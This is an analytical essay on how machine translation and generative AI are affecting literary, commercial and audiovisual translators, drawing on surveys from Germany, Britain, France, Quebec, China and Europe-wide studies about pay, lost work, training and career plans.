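Literary translators in Germany earned an average of €20,363 before tax and social contributions in 2024, according to VdÜ's *Zur Einkommenssituation der Literaturübersetzenden in Deutschland* (2026), which uses data from the artists' social insurance fund. VdÜ describes this as less than a third of the average German income. Its earlier report compared an income of €19,756 in 2022 with a national average of €39,996, which is about half, so the size of the gap depends on which figure is used for average German income. The fund's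 average probably includes part-timers. In Fock and Schickenberg's survey, just under half of literary translators worked full-time and lived on translation alone.

These figures are better evidence of low pay than of any effect of AI. Incomes were about as low in 2022, and in cash terms they rose slightly over the next two years. Translations also grew from 12.4% of new titles in Germany in 2015 to 15% in 2024, so publishers there had not lost interest in foreign books.

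American book translators already had low incomes before language models. PEN America's *Authors Guild Releases Report On Translation Pay, Work Conditions* summarises a survey in which 65% of respondents had a gross income below $20,000 in 2016. While 39% spent more than half their working time on translation, only 17% earned more than half their income from it.

### Early surveys on generative AI

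The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran a survey on generative AI in January 2024. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36% of the translators who responded had lost work because of it, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. At least 7% therefore earned less without losing work, which suggests that some clients were paying lower fees. Most of the translators (77%) expected AI to reduce their income in the future.

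The percentages are less reliable than their wide use in the press suggests. The union invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take part, but only 787 people responded, and only some of them were translators. If 100 were translators, chance alone could shift the 36% figure by about nine points in either direction. People who had lost work also had more reason to respond.

Some of the lost work may not have been literary. Thomas Bunstead, who translates Spanish fiction, stressed the difference between literary and commercial translators when he commented on the survey in a news report reposted on redian.news. Many people do both, so a translator of novels could lose a contract for tourist brochures to AI even if no publisher has changed its practice. Only 8% of the translators surveyed had used generative AI because a publisher or other client asked them to.

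CEATL's *AI Survey for individual literary translators* (2024), a larger European survey from a few months earlier, had similar findings about publishers. It drew answers from 1,497 members of 34 literary translators' associations and 235 other translators. By November 2023, clients had asked only about 10% of them to post-edit a machine translation. Half had tried AI tools on a literary project of their own accord, mostly a few times and for single phrases, and about 70% found them of little or no use.

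In a 2024 survey of book translators by the French authors' organisations SGDL and ADAGP, 79% considered software such as DeepL and Google Translate a threat, and 26% had already seen orders fall. The British and French surveys both suggest that a substantial minority had lost work by 2024, though neither can show how much.

### Harlequin France and other publishers

The clearest case of a publisher replacing its translators is Harlequin France, a HarperCollins company that sells short romances. In late 2025, it began phoning translators to say that their current contracts would be their last. The French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and the campaign group En chair et en os said in a joint press release that several dozen regular translators had received such calls. A communications agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers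 to correct the output.

HarperCollins France described the change more cautiously. In a statement reported in Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), the company said it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators used AI for part of their work. It denied having published any series translated by machine alone. However, Teach Me Tonight's *Harlequin France and AI Translation* (2025) quotes a report in the trade magazine Livres Hebdo that the company had confirmed Fluent Planet would now translate the Azur series. Telling its regular translators to stop goes further than a test, even if a person still corrects every page.

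The company blamed falling sales and said it wanted to keep publishing as many titles as possible at the current price, €4.99 for Azur. Translation takes up a larger share of the price of a cheap book. If a short romance costs €3,000 to translate and sells 5,000 copies, the translation costs 60 cents a copy, or 12% of the cover price. If a €22 novel costs €6,000 to translate and sells as many copies, the translation costs €1.20 a copy, or about 5%. Publishers of cheap series therefore have the most to gain from machine translation, and their readers may be more willing to accept plain prose.

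Translators had little protection when the work stopped. ATLF points out that French publishers don't have to give translators notice, even after twenty years of regular work, and that translators have no right to unemployment benefit. Harlequin's translators could apply to Fluent Planet for lower-paid work, with no guarantee of getting any, and many refused.

Publishers other than Harlequin are also involved. ATLF's *Rapport d'orientation 2026* (2026) names HAU Books as a confirmed user of post-editing. ATLF had also received reports about the publisher Prisma, but planned to collect testimony before deciding whether to act. The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature* (2025) reports that the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning, owned by Simon & Schuster, was testing AI in late 2024 to translate several books into English. Publishers Weekly lists the British academic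 publisher Taylor & Francis among those with similar plans.

AI will translate some books that nobody would have paid a person to translate. Start-ups such as GlobeScribe and Ailaysa offer to translate publishers' older titles, and one seller quoted in Publishers Weekly's *AI Translation Race Accelerates* (2025) said that 98% of English-language books never appear in another language. Translators lose nothing when software translates a book that would otherwise have gone untranslated, and they may gain some editing work. Harlequin's romances are different because translators were already earning a living from them.

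It is hard to say how common the practice is. In February 2026, the German book trade association, the Börsenverein, published *Die Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Buchverlagen*, a survey of 196 specialists and managers at publishing companies. Of those surveyed, 31% rated AI's importance as high or very high, up from 9% a year earlier. The main uses were proofreading, checking sources, brainstorming and research, and translation was not among them. That makes large-scale replacement of translators in Germany unlikely so far, though publishers may be reluctant to publicize something that angers authors and translators.

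### Post-editing at a copy editor's rate

German publishers have nevertheless begun to try post-editing. *Achtung, Übersetzungslektor\*innen* (2025), a notice from VFLL, the association of freelance editors, warns that publishers are offering this work to translators and editors at copy-editing rates. Publishers usually pay about four times as much per page for translation. At a quarter of the average German translation fee, post-editing would pay about €4.80 a page, so a translator would have to post-edit four times as fast as she translates to earn the same per hour. To replace the fees from 1,100 translated pages, she would need to post-edit about 4,400 pages a year, or nearly fifteen 300-page novels.

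VFLL argues that post-editing a book takes nearly as much effort as translating it. Editors and translators have an interest in saying so, and a formulaic romance surely needs less work than a literary novel. But someone still has to check even a good machine draft of a novel against the original and keep each character's voice consistent over 300 pages. If the editor does this properly, a fourfold gain in speed seems out of reach for most fiction.

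Post-editors may also lose the royalty. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a minimum royalty for translators of 0.8% on hardcovers, starting with the 5,001st copy sold. The table applies this rate to a 300-page novel priced at €20 before tax, and compares it with post-editing at a quarter of the page fee and no royalty.

| Copies sold | Translator's fee and royalty | Post-editor's fee |
|---|---|---|
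| 5,000 | €5,781 | €1,445 |
| 10,000 | €6,581 | €1,445 |
| 50,000 | €12,981 | €1,445 |

Most books never sell 50,000 copies, so the page fee matters more than the royalty to most translators. But if one book becomes a bestseller, its royalty can make up for several badly paid ones.

Copyright may also give publishers a reason to keep a person involved. The US Copyright Office does not protect works that AI generates without meaningful human authorship. Freeman, speaking for GlobeScribe, told Publishers Weekly that American publishers therefore risked seeing AI translations they had paid for enter the public domain, whereas British law protects computer-generated writing. The risk is smaller for a recent novel, because anyone who copied the translation would still infringe the copyright in the original. It is more serious for a new translation of a classic whose original anyone can use.

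### What translators' associations have obtained

ATLF wants contracts to forbid publishers from using translations to train AI and from using AI to translate. It also wants to prevent the use of AI when publishers exploit secondary rights, such as adaptation rights, and supports labels that tell readers how a book was made. Such clauses would most obviously belong in the code of practice that ATLF negotiates with the French publishers' association. A renegotiation was due to begin in November 2025, but ATLF suspended it amid internal disputes. Five board members, including the president, announced their departure before the 2026 general meeting, and the association's main public funder postponed a decision on its grant. By April 2026, ATLF had made returning to the talks a priority and was still waiting for a meeting with HarperCollins.

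ATLF had more success with two publishers of webtoons, comics designed for reading on a phone, that had been using translations without acquiring the rights. After months of negotiation, ATLF drew up a contract for the translators, and compensation was due soon. Copyright gave the association a strong position because the platforms had already published the translations and needed the translators' permission. Copyright gives translators less leverage over future books if a publisher can start from a machine draft.

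In Britain, the Society of Authors demanded that AI developers obtain authors' consent, pay them and disclose which works they use, as The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports. Meeting these demands about training data could bring translators some money, but wouldn't stop a publisher from using the finished software.

German translators have tried to refuse post-editing collectively. VdÜ (2025) advises its members against post-editing on terms they do not control. A boycott would achieve little if freelance editors took the jobs instead, and representatives of both professions met in December 2024 to discuss the problem. But low incomes make refusal difficult. VdÜ (2025) said that many translators were leaving the profession because they could no longer afford to stay in it, and accused publishers of using AI to push fees down.

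Even a clause that translators win may have limited effect. Of the German print contracts that VdÜ could assess, 38% fell short of the court's minimum royalty, down from 49% in the previous survey. Either the rate was too low or the publisher deducted the royalty from the page fee. But the share of contracts that met every minimum in VdÜ's 2014 agreement with several publishers fell from almost 10% to about 5%. A ban on AI would be even harder to enforce, because translators can't invoke it if they never get the contract.

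American translators have less of a common standard for their terms. PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* draws on interviews with 17 translators and 20 editors between January 2025 and February 2026. According to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*, publishers settle terms case by case, which may keep pay down for translators of languages they consider less commercial.

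### Subtitling and dubbing

Few audiovisual translators have a book translator's claim to royalties. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026) analysed answers from 1,841 people in 23 countries, collected between June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Nearly all (95.5%) were freelance or self-employed, and 43.4% never worked directly for a broadcaster, producer or other end client. Asked which contract they signed most often, 42.7% named a confidentiality agreement and only 16.8% an authors' rights contract.

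Respondents' pay was roughly typical of workers in their countries, with 37.6% earning less than the national median wage, 24% earning the median and 38% earning more. The researchers emphasise that 62% earned the median or less, although 69% had at least a master's degree. Typical pay is disappointing for such an educated group, but it is much better than what German book translators earn. However, the question assumed a full working week, so the answers don't show any shortage of work.

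Pay varied greatly between countries. To cover one adult's average monthly spending, a typical respondent had to translate 86 minutes of film in France, 132 in Germany and 460 in Lithuania. Experience made no statistically significant difference to pay, possibly because many agencies pay everyone the same rate. Translators with international clients or direct access to end clients tended to earn more.

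Respondents rated their working conditions 2.53 out of 5 on average and most often described them as "underpaid". Nikolić and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, which may have attracted dissatisfied people. Still, the survey shows that complaints about subtitling rates are older than language models.

### Machine drafts and growth in entertainment

In a machine-first workflow, software transcribes the dialogue and translates it, and a person corrects the wording and timing. A correct translation may still need rewriting, because a subtitle has to be short enough to read before the next one appears, and a dubbed line should roughly fit the actor's lips. Game translators often receive isolated lines without seeing the scene, so they may not know whether "Open" is an instruction to the player or a sign on a shop.

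Machine translation was already affecting subtitlers before ChatGPT. Nikolić and colleagues cite a study by Pidchamook, who interviewed a dozen Thai subtitlers repeatedly between 2017 and 2019. Machine translation could make their work easier, but the companies that introduced it also cut rates, and some experienced subtitlers left the industry. The interviews can't show how common this was, but the subtitlers described the same combination of faster work and lower pay that commercial translators face with post-editing.

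Reliable figures are lacking on how much subtitling now starts from a machine draft, and games are even less well documented. Among respondents to the European survey who worked mainly in one field, 75% named subtitling, 14% dubbing and 3.2% (about 40 people) games. That last group is too small to show much about game translators' pay, even in 2022.

In the 2026 European Language Industry Survey, business from entertainment, arts and culture increased, although freelancers reported less work overall. This is the most encouraging recent evidence, because an increase would be surprising if machine drafts had already destroyed most demand for audiovisual translators. Part of the increase may be a recovery, since streaming companies cut their budgets sharply after ordering a great deal during the pandemic, and the Hollywood strikes of 2023 interrupted production. Some of the growth could also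 have come from museums or festivals, which the category is broad enough to include.

More business does not necessarily mean more income, either. The German manga market is booming, yet VdÜ's *Offener Brief der Manga- und Light-Novel-Übersetzenden im deutschsprachigen Raum* (2024) cites an internal survey in which 57% of respondents could not imagine continuing long-term under current conditions. About a quarter of active manga translators took part.

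## Entry into the profession and translator training

Beginners would normally take over the clients of experienced translators who leave. Most beginners used to learn on simple texts that paid too little to interest anyone else. An agency might give a new graduate a pump manufacturer's web shop to translate, then have a senior colleague revise the translation and explain the corrections. After enough of these jobs, the graduate could list completed projects and ask for manuals or contracts.

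Bowker and Rodrigues point out that AI increasingly translates the general, straightforward texts on which trainees used to learn. Clients give these texts to software first for much the same reasons that agencies gave them to beginners, which are that they require little specialist knowledge and a mistake rarely does much harm. The remaining work is harder on average, and a client who pays a person to translate a drug leaflet wants someone who has done it before.

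### What a trainee costs an agency

Suppose a senior translator costs an agency €40 an hour and a trainee €18. The senior translates a 1,000-word text in three hours, for €120. The trainee needs four hours, and the senior spends another hour revising, which comes to €112. The agency saves €8 and trains a future colleague. But if the senior can start from a machine draft and finish in an hour and a half, the text costs €60, and having the trainee translate it instead costs the agency €52 more.

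The trainee could correct the machine draft instead. If she takes two hours and the senior still spends an hour checking, the job costs €76, €16 more than if the senior worked alone. She also has to find errors in fluent text, a skill that translators have mostly learned by translating and having someone correct their work.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real and exists in other professions too. Bowker and Rodrigues quote a university professor who was considering using AI instead of a student research assistant, because students' "value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns". An agency that expects to need senior translators in ten years may still pay to train beginners, but they may be working for a competitor by then, and an agency that has just lost most of its profit is unlikely to plan that far ahead.

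A freelance beginner has no employer to make this investment and needs clients who will try someone without references. Siddiq and Zhang found that a strong profile on Upwork seems to bring in less extra work than it used to, and demand has moved towards cheaper freelancers. That could help a beginner willing to work for very little, though she also competes with software that costs even less.

### Beginners' rates in China

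The four Chinese translators whom 叮叮猫 interviewed for a July 2026 article say this path into the profession has closed. According to them, clients don't choose newcomers because they have no project experience, so their CVs stay empty.

Anna, who now runs a translation company, went freelance around 2012. She had few credentials beyond her certificates and charged beginners' rates, but there was so much work, including interpreting, that she earned over 200,000 yuan in her first year. Within two or three years she had clients of her own. Pan Ting, who is 29, started in 2019 with a job at a patent translation company and took on freelance work in her spare time.

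| Work | Period | Yuan per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Anna as a beginner | About 2012 | 70–90 |
| Anna's best-paid translations | Mid-2010s | 350–500 |
| Typical beginner | 2019 | 80–120 |
| Low-end offers | 2026 | 30–40 |
| Pan Ting with direct clients | 2026 | 200 |

Beginners were always paid much less than established translators, but the low-end offers of 2026 are less than half of what a typical beginner got in 2019. Pan Ting made about 3,000 yuan a month from her freelance work that year. To earn that, she would have had to translate 30,000 characters a month at 100 yuan per thousand characters, or almost 86,000 at 35 yuan.

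The article is weaker evidence for translators than for interpreters. Its clearest examples of beginners being unable to enter the profession concern interpreting, where clients want people with five or ten years' experience for important conferences, and the small trade fairs where novices used to practise pay 300 to 500 yuan a day. For written translation, the evidence is mainly lower rates and the break-up of online groups where freelancers used to find jobs. The article is also limited because none of the four is a beginner today.

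AI is only one of the causes. The pandemic stopped international meetings, and foreign companies later cut back their business in China. Pan Ting's freelance income peaked at more than 10,000 yuan a month in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release, and agencies then began to cut her rates.

### Fewer places for interns

European students often get their first professional experience as interns. In the 2025 survey by ELIS Research, 35% of agencies (62 of 179) took no interns, up from 25% a year earlier. Most of these agencies said they were too small or lacked the resources. Others had no suitable work, or had given up their office and found it impractical to supervise interns remotely.

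Part of the increase probably comes from the sample, because the agencies that answered in 2025 were smaller on average. If half of small agencies and 15% of larger ones refuse interns, for instance, a sample with ten percentage points more small agencies would contain 3.5 points more refusals, about a third of the increase. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, the 2026 edition again showed signs of this reluctance, but ELIS Research did not yet have enough data to call it a trend.

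Companies that do accept interns would like them to stay about twice as long, which suggests that trainees take a while to become useful. They also complain that interns mainly want to translate, though agencies may need more help with project management.

Students usually have to find an internship themselves, and they ranked this among their biggest challenges. Their main concern was their professional future, which 83% named as a challenge. Students who had done an internship expected much less market growth and far fewer job opportunities than those who had not, and their views were closer to those of agencies and freelancers.

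Students who have done internships may be more pessimistic because they have seen how little work comes in. Many will have worked at small agencies, where business was worse than at the largest companies. But ELIS Research did not ask the same students before and after their internships. Those with internship experience may also be closer to graduation and have started looking for jobs, which could make them more pessimistic. Almost all of them said they were satisfied with the internships themselves.

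Bowker and Rodrigues asked Quebec's translators how AI had affected their willingness to supervise students. Of the 196 who answered, 148 said the question did not apply to them. The table shows the answers of the other 48.

| Willingness to supervise a student | Translators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer willing | 13 | 27.1% |
| Less willing | 10 | 20.8% |
| As willing as before | 18 | 37.5% |
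| More willing | 7 | 14.6% |

Nearly half had therefore become reluctant, but the group is very small. Even if the 48 were a random sample of Quebec's supervisors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 62%. Some of the reluctant supervisors may have too little work left to share with a student, and others may not want to train someone for a profession they have doubts about.

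A shortage of supervisors would matter more in Quebec than in places where internships are optional, because a degree there counts towards the title of certified translator only if it includes a placement. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that employers make more use of public subsidies. One Canadian programme pays up to half the cost of a young employee at a company or public body, and up to 70% at a non-profit. In the example above, a subsidy of half the trainee's wages would cut the cost of the post-edited text from €76 to €58, slightly less than the senior would cost alone.

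LIND (2025), the European Commission's language industry group, reported progress on an online platform that advertises traineeships in companies and public services. The platform should make traineeships easier to find, but it doesn't reduce the cost of supervising trainees.

### Student numbers

University staff who answered the 2025 ELIS reported a fall in student numbers and expected it to continue. The average number of students starting a bachelor's programme fell 13%, from 117 to 102. Averages also fell for master's degrees in interpreting and in combined translation and interpreting, but not for master's degrees in translation alone.

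If fear of AI were the main cause, translation degrees should have lost students before interpreting degrees did. But most people who started a master's in 2024 had chosen to study languages before ChatGPT came out, so a change in attitudes would appear first among bachelor's students. The averages also depend on which universities take part, and only 137 staff members responded, 71% of them from universities in the European Master's in Translation network.

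ELIS Research thinks public interest in AI has made languages an even less obvious career choice. This could reduce enrolment regardless of how many jobs are left, because an 18-year-old who believes translators have no future will study something else. But many school-leavers had already lost interest in languages for other reasons, particularly in English-speaking countries. CIOL describes these countries as outliers, with stronger interest in languages elsewhere, especially in multilingual regions.

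In Britain, only 2.97% of A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18, were in languages in 2024, according to ATC's *Universities hold the key to reversing the UK's language crisis*. The government recruited just 43% of the language teachers it wanted. Even without generative AI, fewer teachers mean fewer pupils who can go on to a language degree, and later fewer graduates who can teach.

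### Why courses close

ATC says 28 British universities have closed modern language courses since 2014. The closures began long before language models could have affected them. Language departments have also lost staff in recent cuts, but Times Higher Education's *UK job cuts hit English and modern languages staff hardest* reports that academic staff numbers fell in nursing, psychology and social work as well. Charles Forsdick, a professor of French, told the magazine that universities often base such cuts on short-term projections of student demand.

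Bowker and Rodrigues report falling registrations in Canadian translation programmes, citing a May 2023 Radio-Canada report on the University of Ottawa's decision to suspend its programmes. ChatGPT had been released less than six months earlier, so language models can hardly have caused the decline, although Google Translate and DeepL may already have discouraged some applicants.

The best-known closure is in Monterey, California, where Middlebury College will end its in-person graduate programmes by June 2027. Slator's *Middlebury University to Phase Out Graduate Programs in Monterey* lists translation, conference interpretation and localisation management among the degrees affected. In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, the college's president, Ian Baucom, called the closure a financial decision. Enrolment had fluctuated for 15 years and fallen steeply after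 the pandemic, as it had in other US residential graduate programmes. The Monterey institute had run large deficits for several years and missed the targets of a rescue plan adopted in 2024.

Baucom did not mention AI, and the decision was not specific to translation, since Middlebury is also ending its degrees in international policy and nuclear nonproliferation there. It initially kept four online degrees, including one in localisation project management, but decided in April 2026 to end those too.

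Soka University of America (2026) is taking over the campus and plans to continue some of the programmes from autumn 2027. It will teach translation only between Chinese and English, and will offer Spanish only for interpreting. This fits the stronger demand for interpreters, but the number of applicants in each language could explain it just as well.

The price of such a degree may deter even students who are not worried about AI. Soka University of America's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* lists full-time tuition as $22,500 a semester. Four semesters would cost $90,000, about one and a half times the typical annual pay of a salaried American translator or interpreter. More than 95% of admitted students receive a scholarship, so most would pay less.

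There is still no good count of translation programme closures across Europe. University staff who answered the 2025 ELIS reported no drop in the number of programmes, though universities that had closed theirs would have had little reason to answer. In June 2026, *Online Survey* (Kolehmainen, 2026) was still collecting examples of language programmes that European universities had closed, cut or opened.

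### The 2026 training framework

Universities that still train translators are changing what they teach. Kocijančič Pokorn and colleagues completed the new framework for the European Master's in Translation in September 2026, four years after the previous update. It covers five areas of competence: language and culture, transferring meaning between languages, technology, subject knowledge and research, and working with clients and colleagues.

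The new edition defines "translator" broadly enough to include post-editors, technical writers and project managers. Graduates should know how to use translation software and, in some cases, help to develop it. The team also questions the old rule that people should translate only into their mother tongue. Because more organisations work in English, some need translators who can write it as a second language. But machines also write English well, so this may not be a safe speciality.

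In the 2025 ELIS, students named machine translation as the most widely used technology in their courses, slightly ahead of translation memory. Generative AI was a regular part of courses for 19% of students and an occasional part for another 45%. Twenty teachers said they had formal rules for its use, and another twenty said they had none.

Students who get too much help from AI could miss out on the practice that beginners used to get from simple paid jobs. Universities can provide some of that practice through simulated translation bureaus, which students run themselves, handling everything from the client's request to the final revision. Bowker and Rodrigues recommend them for Canada, where they seem to be less common than in Europe, but warn that they take a lot of planning. A small department facing budget cuts may struggle to run one.

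The framework can't yet have affected anyone's job prospects, since students who start a two-year degree under it in 2026 won't graduate until 2028. Employers may not notice the difference even then, because only 7% of agencies and 19% of language departments in ELIS considered membership of the network when hiring.

### Do graduates find work?

Employers' answers suggest graduates face more competition for fewer posts. In the 2025 ELIS, 30% of agencies said recruitment took more effort than before, compared with 45% a year earlier. ELIS Research concluded that recruiting was becoming easier, which usually means finding a job is becoming harder. Agencies also planned to hire less than they had the year before. Canada's Translation Bureau almost halved its number of student translators in the year to March 2026.

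A quarter of agencies expected to recruit for AI-related roles in 2025, though ELIS Research notes that such plans often do not materialise. Most students wanted to work as translators or editors, and far fewer were interested in project management. Agencies were satisfied with the language skills of the master's graduates they had hired but considered their industry knowledge and project management skills too weak. Learning more about project management might improve students' job prospects, but some large companies have been cutting project managers as well.

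ELIS has little data on graduates who go freelance, because few people under 30 answer it and the average age of respondents is in the forties. This does not prove that young people have stopped entering the profession, since the survey relies heavily on associations that many beginners have not joined. The least experienced group made up only 3% of freelance respondents, or about 20 people. Of these, 41% thought freelancing had a sustainable future, but if two or three people had changed their answer, the figure would have moved by more than ten points.

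Respondents with two to five years' experience reported a sharp drop in satisfaction with their earnings. ELIS Research notes that many people at this stage are starting a family, so losing income is particularly hard for them.

One academic quoted by CIOL says translation graduates have moved into other roles that combine languages, culture and technology, and calls this an exciting time for them. The academic gives no numbers, and universities have an interest in presenting their graduates' prospects well. A less encouraging example from the Chinese interviews is Tianyi, who has a master's degree in translation and a demanding interpreting certificate. She now works in customer experience and interprets only occasionally, but employment statistics would count her as a graduate who had found a job.

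## What translators expect and how they plan to respond

A graduate like Tianyi can change careers fairly easily. Many established translators are also thinking of leaving the profession, even though they have clients and a reputation to lose.

In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators in Quebec whether they were considering leaving the profession because of AI translation tools. Of the 197 who answered, 29.4% said yes, 52.8% said no and 17.8% were undecided. The question came halfway through a long questionnaire, and another 110 people had answered the first few questions but not this one. If none of them were thinking of leaving, the share who said yes would fall to 19% of all 307.

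The translators felt less negative about AI itself than this might suggest. The largest group, 44%, had mixed feelings, while over a quarter were positive, just over a fifth were negative, and 4% had no strong feelings. Mixed feelings are reasonable, since AI speeds up part of the job but also gives clients a reason to pay translators less.

In the British survey of 381 ITI members, 66% intended to stay in the profession for at least five more years (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025*, 2025). Bowker and Rodrigues consider the situation in Quebec somewhat starker, and the wording of the questions supports their view. The British question covered every reason for leaving, including retirement, and 29% of the respondents were 60 or older. The Quebec question covered only AI, so it should have produced fewer potential leavers. However,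 the British answers date from August and September 2024, more than a year before the Quebec answers, so the difference may be due as much to timing as to country.

Before ChatGPT, fewer translators seem to have been considering leaving. In the French association's 2022 survey, 9% were thinking of changing careers, and another 15% planned to diversify until translation was no longer their main activity. In the 2025 European survey, 23% of freelancers were considering giving up freelance work. The surveys differ too much in their questions and countries to establish a trend, and some people think about leaving for years without doing it.

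### The profession's future and their own

Translators tend to be more pessimistic about the profession than about their own work. In January 2026, CIOL asked its members how they felt about their own prospects for the year. Hebblethwaite (2026), in *How Are You Feeling About 2026?*, reports that 42% were pessimistic and nearly a third were optimistic, which leaves about a quarter neutral. CIOL stresses that most respondents were optimistic or neutral, but about two-thirds were pessimistic or neutral. CIOL doesn't give the number of respondents. They included interpreters, whose comments were more confident, so translators alone may have been more pessimistic.

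*From Post-Editing to Expertise* (2025), by the translation company Acolad, reports a much higher figure, with 84% of the linguists it surveyed expecting demand for human translators to fall and demand for post-editing to grow. Acolad gives no sample size, country or method, so the exact percentage means little and can't be taken as a result for Britain. The company also sells the expert review that its article recommends to clients.

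The two results can both be accurate, because a translator can expect demand to fall and still trust their own clients to stay. Some of CIOL's optimists still heard from regular clients, and one had no gaps in their schedule in 2025. But if most translators expect to do better than the profession as a whole, some of them will be wrong.

### How earlier expectations turned out

In the European Language Industry Survey, freelancers' forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all proved too high. Even their nearly flat forecast for 2025 was probably too high, since the 2026 edition again reported a falling volume of work. Freelancers' forecasts of modest growth are therefore weak evidence that growth is coming.

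Forecasts about where work would come from have not been much more accurate. In 2022, far more European freelancers expected their share of business from direct clients to rise than to fall. That share was about 45% then, and Sakamoto and colleagues cite an average of 41% from the survey's 2024 edition. Different people answered the two surveys, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign of the expected increase.

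Many translators also underestimated the technology. At a strategy day in January 2026, CIOL concluded that AI had progressed much faster than expected over the previous year, including in Arabic and Chinese. The institute now thinks its long-standing message that AI performs poorly in non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of them. Translators who relied on that message to choose a working language may be less protected from AI than they expected.

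### Why many stay

The British survey gives some idea of what translators would lose by leaving. Sakamoto and colleagues compared their respondents with 3,427 academics at British universities, who had answered a similar questionnaire for a study published in 2019. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

| Aspect of working life | Translators | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| General wellbeing | 3.52 | 3.44 |
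| Control at work | 2.91 | 3.45 |
| Relations with clients or employer | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Balance between work and home | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Freedom from stress | 3.35 | 3.11 |
| Working environment | 4.09 | 3.61 |

Translators scored higher on everything except control. They can usually decide where they work and when to take holidays, but they have little influence over how agencies organise a job. They were also less positive about money and the future. About half thought their pay was unfair for their experience, roughly twice as many as thought it was fair. Their average score for having a successful and sustainable career was 2.85, slightly below neutral.

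Penet and colleagues found a similar contrast in their survey of 216 freelancers in Britain, conducted in October 2023 and reported in a 2026 article. Although 72.4% thought conditions had deteriorated, 69.3% found their work fulfilling. The respondents' median profit, adjusted to a full working week, was £28,125 a year, compared with median salaries of £40,000 for British graduates and £29,500 for people without a degree. Almost 93% of the respondents had a degree.

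The researchers call this a "motivation-satisfaction paradox". It is less paradoxical if translators accept lower pay in return for work they enjoy and hours they control. Some can afford this because a partner's income or a pension covers part of the household's costs. But the exchange is only fair while the work stays enjoyable. When asked how working conditions might change, several respondents feared that post-editing would take over and leave less room for creativity.

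To assess overall job quality, Penet and colleagues sorted respondents' written comments into seven categories devised by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions. Comments were mostly negative in six categories, including earnings, job prospects and work intensity, and mostly positive only on working time. The comments probably make the job look worse than respondents considered it, because people write more about what annoys them. When asked directly about their working conditions, 52.8% were satisfied and 29% were dissatisfied.

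The type of client also seems to matter. In *The Good Life?*, Lambert, Penet and Walker (2026) analysed the same survey together with three focus groups. Translators who worked only for agencies rated their fulfilment at 3.23 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for those who worked only for direct clients. The second group had only 18 people, but the difference is too large to be easily explained by chance.

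Older translators have less time to recover the cost of retraining, which gives them another reason to stay. The average ITI respondent was 54. Suppose retraining costs £20,000 in fees and lost income, and the new job pays £4,000 a year more. Recovering the cost takes five years, so a translator who plans to retire in six would gain little. A 30-year-old would benefit for decades. Surveys of mostly older translators may therefore underestimate how many younger ones will leave.

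### What happens to professional identity

Translators who stay in the profession may still stop seeing themselves as translators in the traditional sense. Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators, all but two of them Chinese, and analysed survey responses from 268 others who used generative AI.

Most of the interviewees (63.4%) said AI had done little to change their professional identity, often because they had already done post-editing or used AI only for routine tasks. Another 24.3% felt that it undermined their skills and the recognition they received. The remaining 12.2% had redefined their work; one company translator, for example, now considered himself a finance specialist with language skills. Some interviewees described themselves as "supervisors" or "word surgeons", while beginners more often chose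 terms such as "brick carriers" or "word babysitters".

Just over half of the interviewees reported lower rates, tighter deadlines and less work, so this group must have included some of those whose sense of identity had stayed much the same. A client wrongly attributed one interviewee's creative work to AI, which hurts a translator's reputation as well as their pride.

In the survey, people who knew more about generative AI reported less job dissatisfaction caused by it, but the relationship was weak. Mao and Zheng's full statistical model explained only 8.5% of the differences in dissatisfaction and 1.6% of the differences in perceived loss of status. They also had to leave out 84 people who did not use generative AI, some of whom may have avoided it because they felt threatened, so the results reflect the feelings of AI users better than those of the whole profession.

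### Specialising

Most translators who want to stay in the profession are trying to adapt on their own. Bowker and Rodrigues asked respondents in Quebec how they were already trying to sustain their careers, and the most common answers were specialising and further training. Far fewer were collaborating with other translators. Yet more than half of the respondents listed general translation among their fields. They could choose several answers to both questions, so some may be developing a speciality while earning a living from general work.

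The case for specialising is that language models have less text to learn from in narrow fields, and mistakes there tend to do more harm. But a speciality does not guarantee a good income. Nearly three-quarters of the freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's Belgian and Swiss surveys called themselves specialists, yet 49% of the Belgians were dissatisfied with their earnings. The choice of field also matters. Law and finance are common specialities, but European freelancers' business from legal and financial clients did badly in 2024.

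The 2025 European Language Industry Survey found less specialisation, despite the advice to specialise. This may be because a different mix of people responded, or because translators who were short of work accepted jobs outside their field. None of these surveys compares the income of people who specialised with that of similar people who didn't, so there is no good evidence yet that specialising protects income. It could work well for a translator with rare knowledge and less well if hundreds of colleagues choose the same field.

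### Finding direct clients

The evidence is stronger for direct clients. In the British survey, translators with a larger share of direct clients felt more in control, were more satisfied with their careers and were more likely to consider their pay fair. ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) recommends building relationships with direct clients and says translators who had more of them reported fairer pay. The researchers measured only whether pay felt fair, not how high it was.

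Actual rates are also higher for work from direct clients. In Belgium in 2024, the median was €0.12 a word from direct clients and €0.09 from agencies. Suppose a translator handles 400,000 words a year and increases direct clients' share of that work from 36%, the average in the British survey, to 60%. At the Belgian rates, her revenue rises from €40,320 to €43,200, or about 7%. If she spends an extra 100 hours a year finding clients and chasing payments, she earns just under €29 an hour for that time, which is less than Belgian agencies typically pay for an hour of revision.

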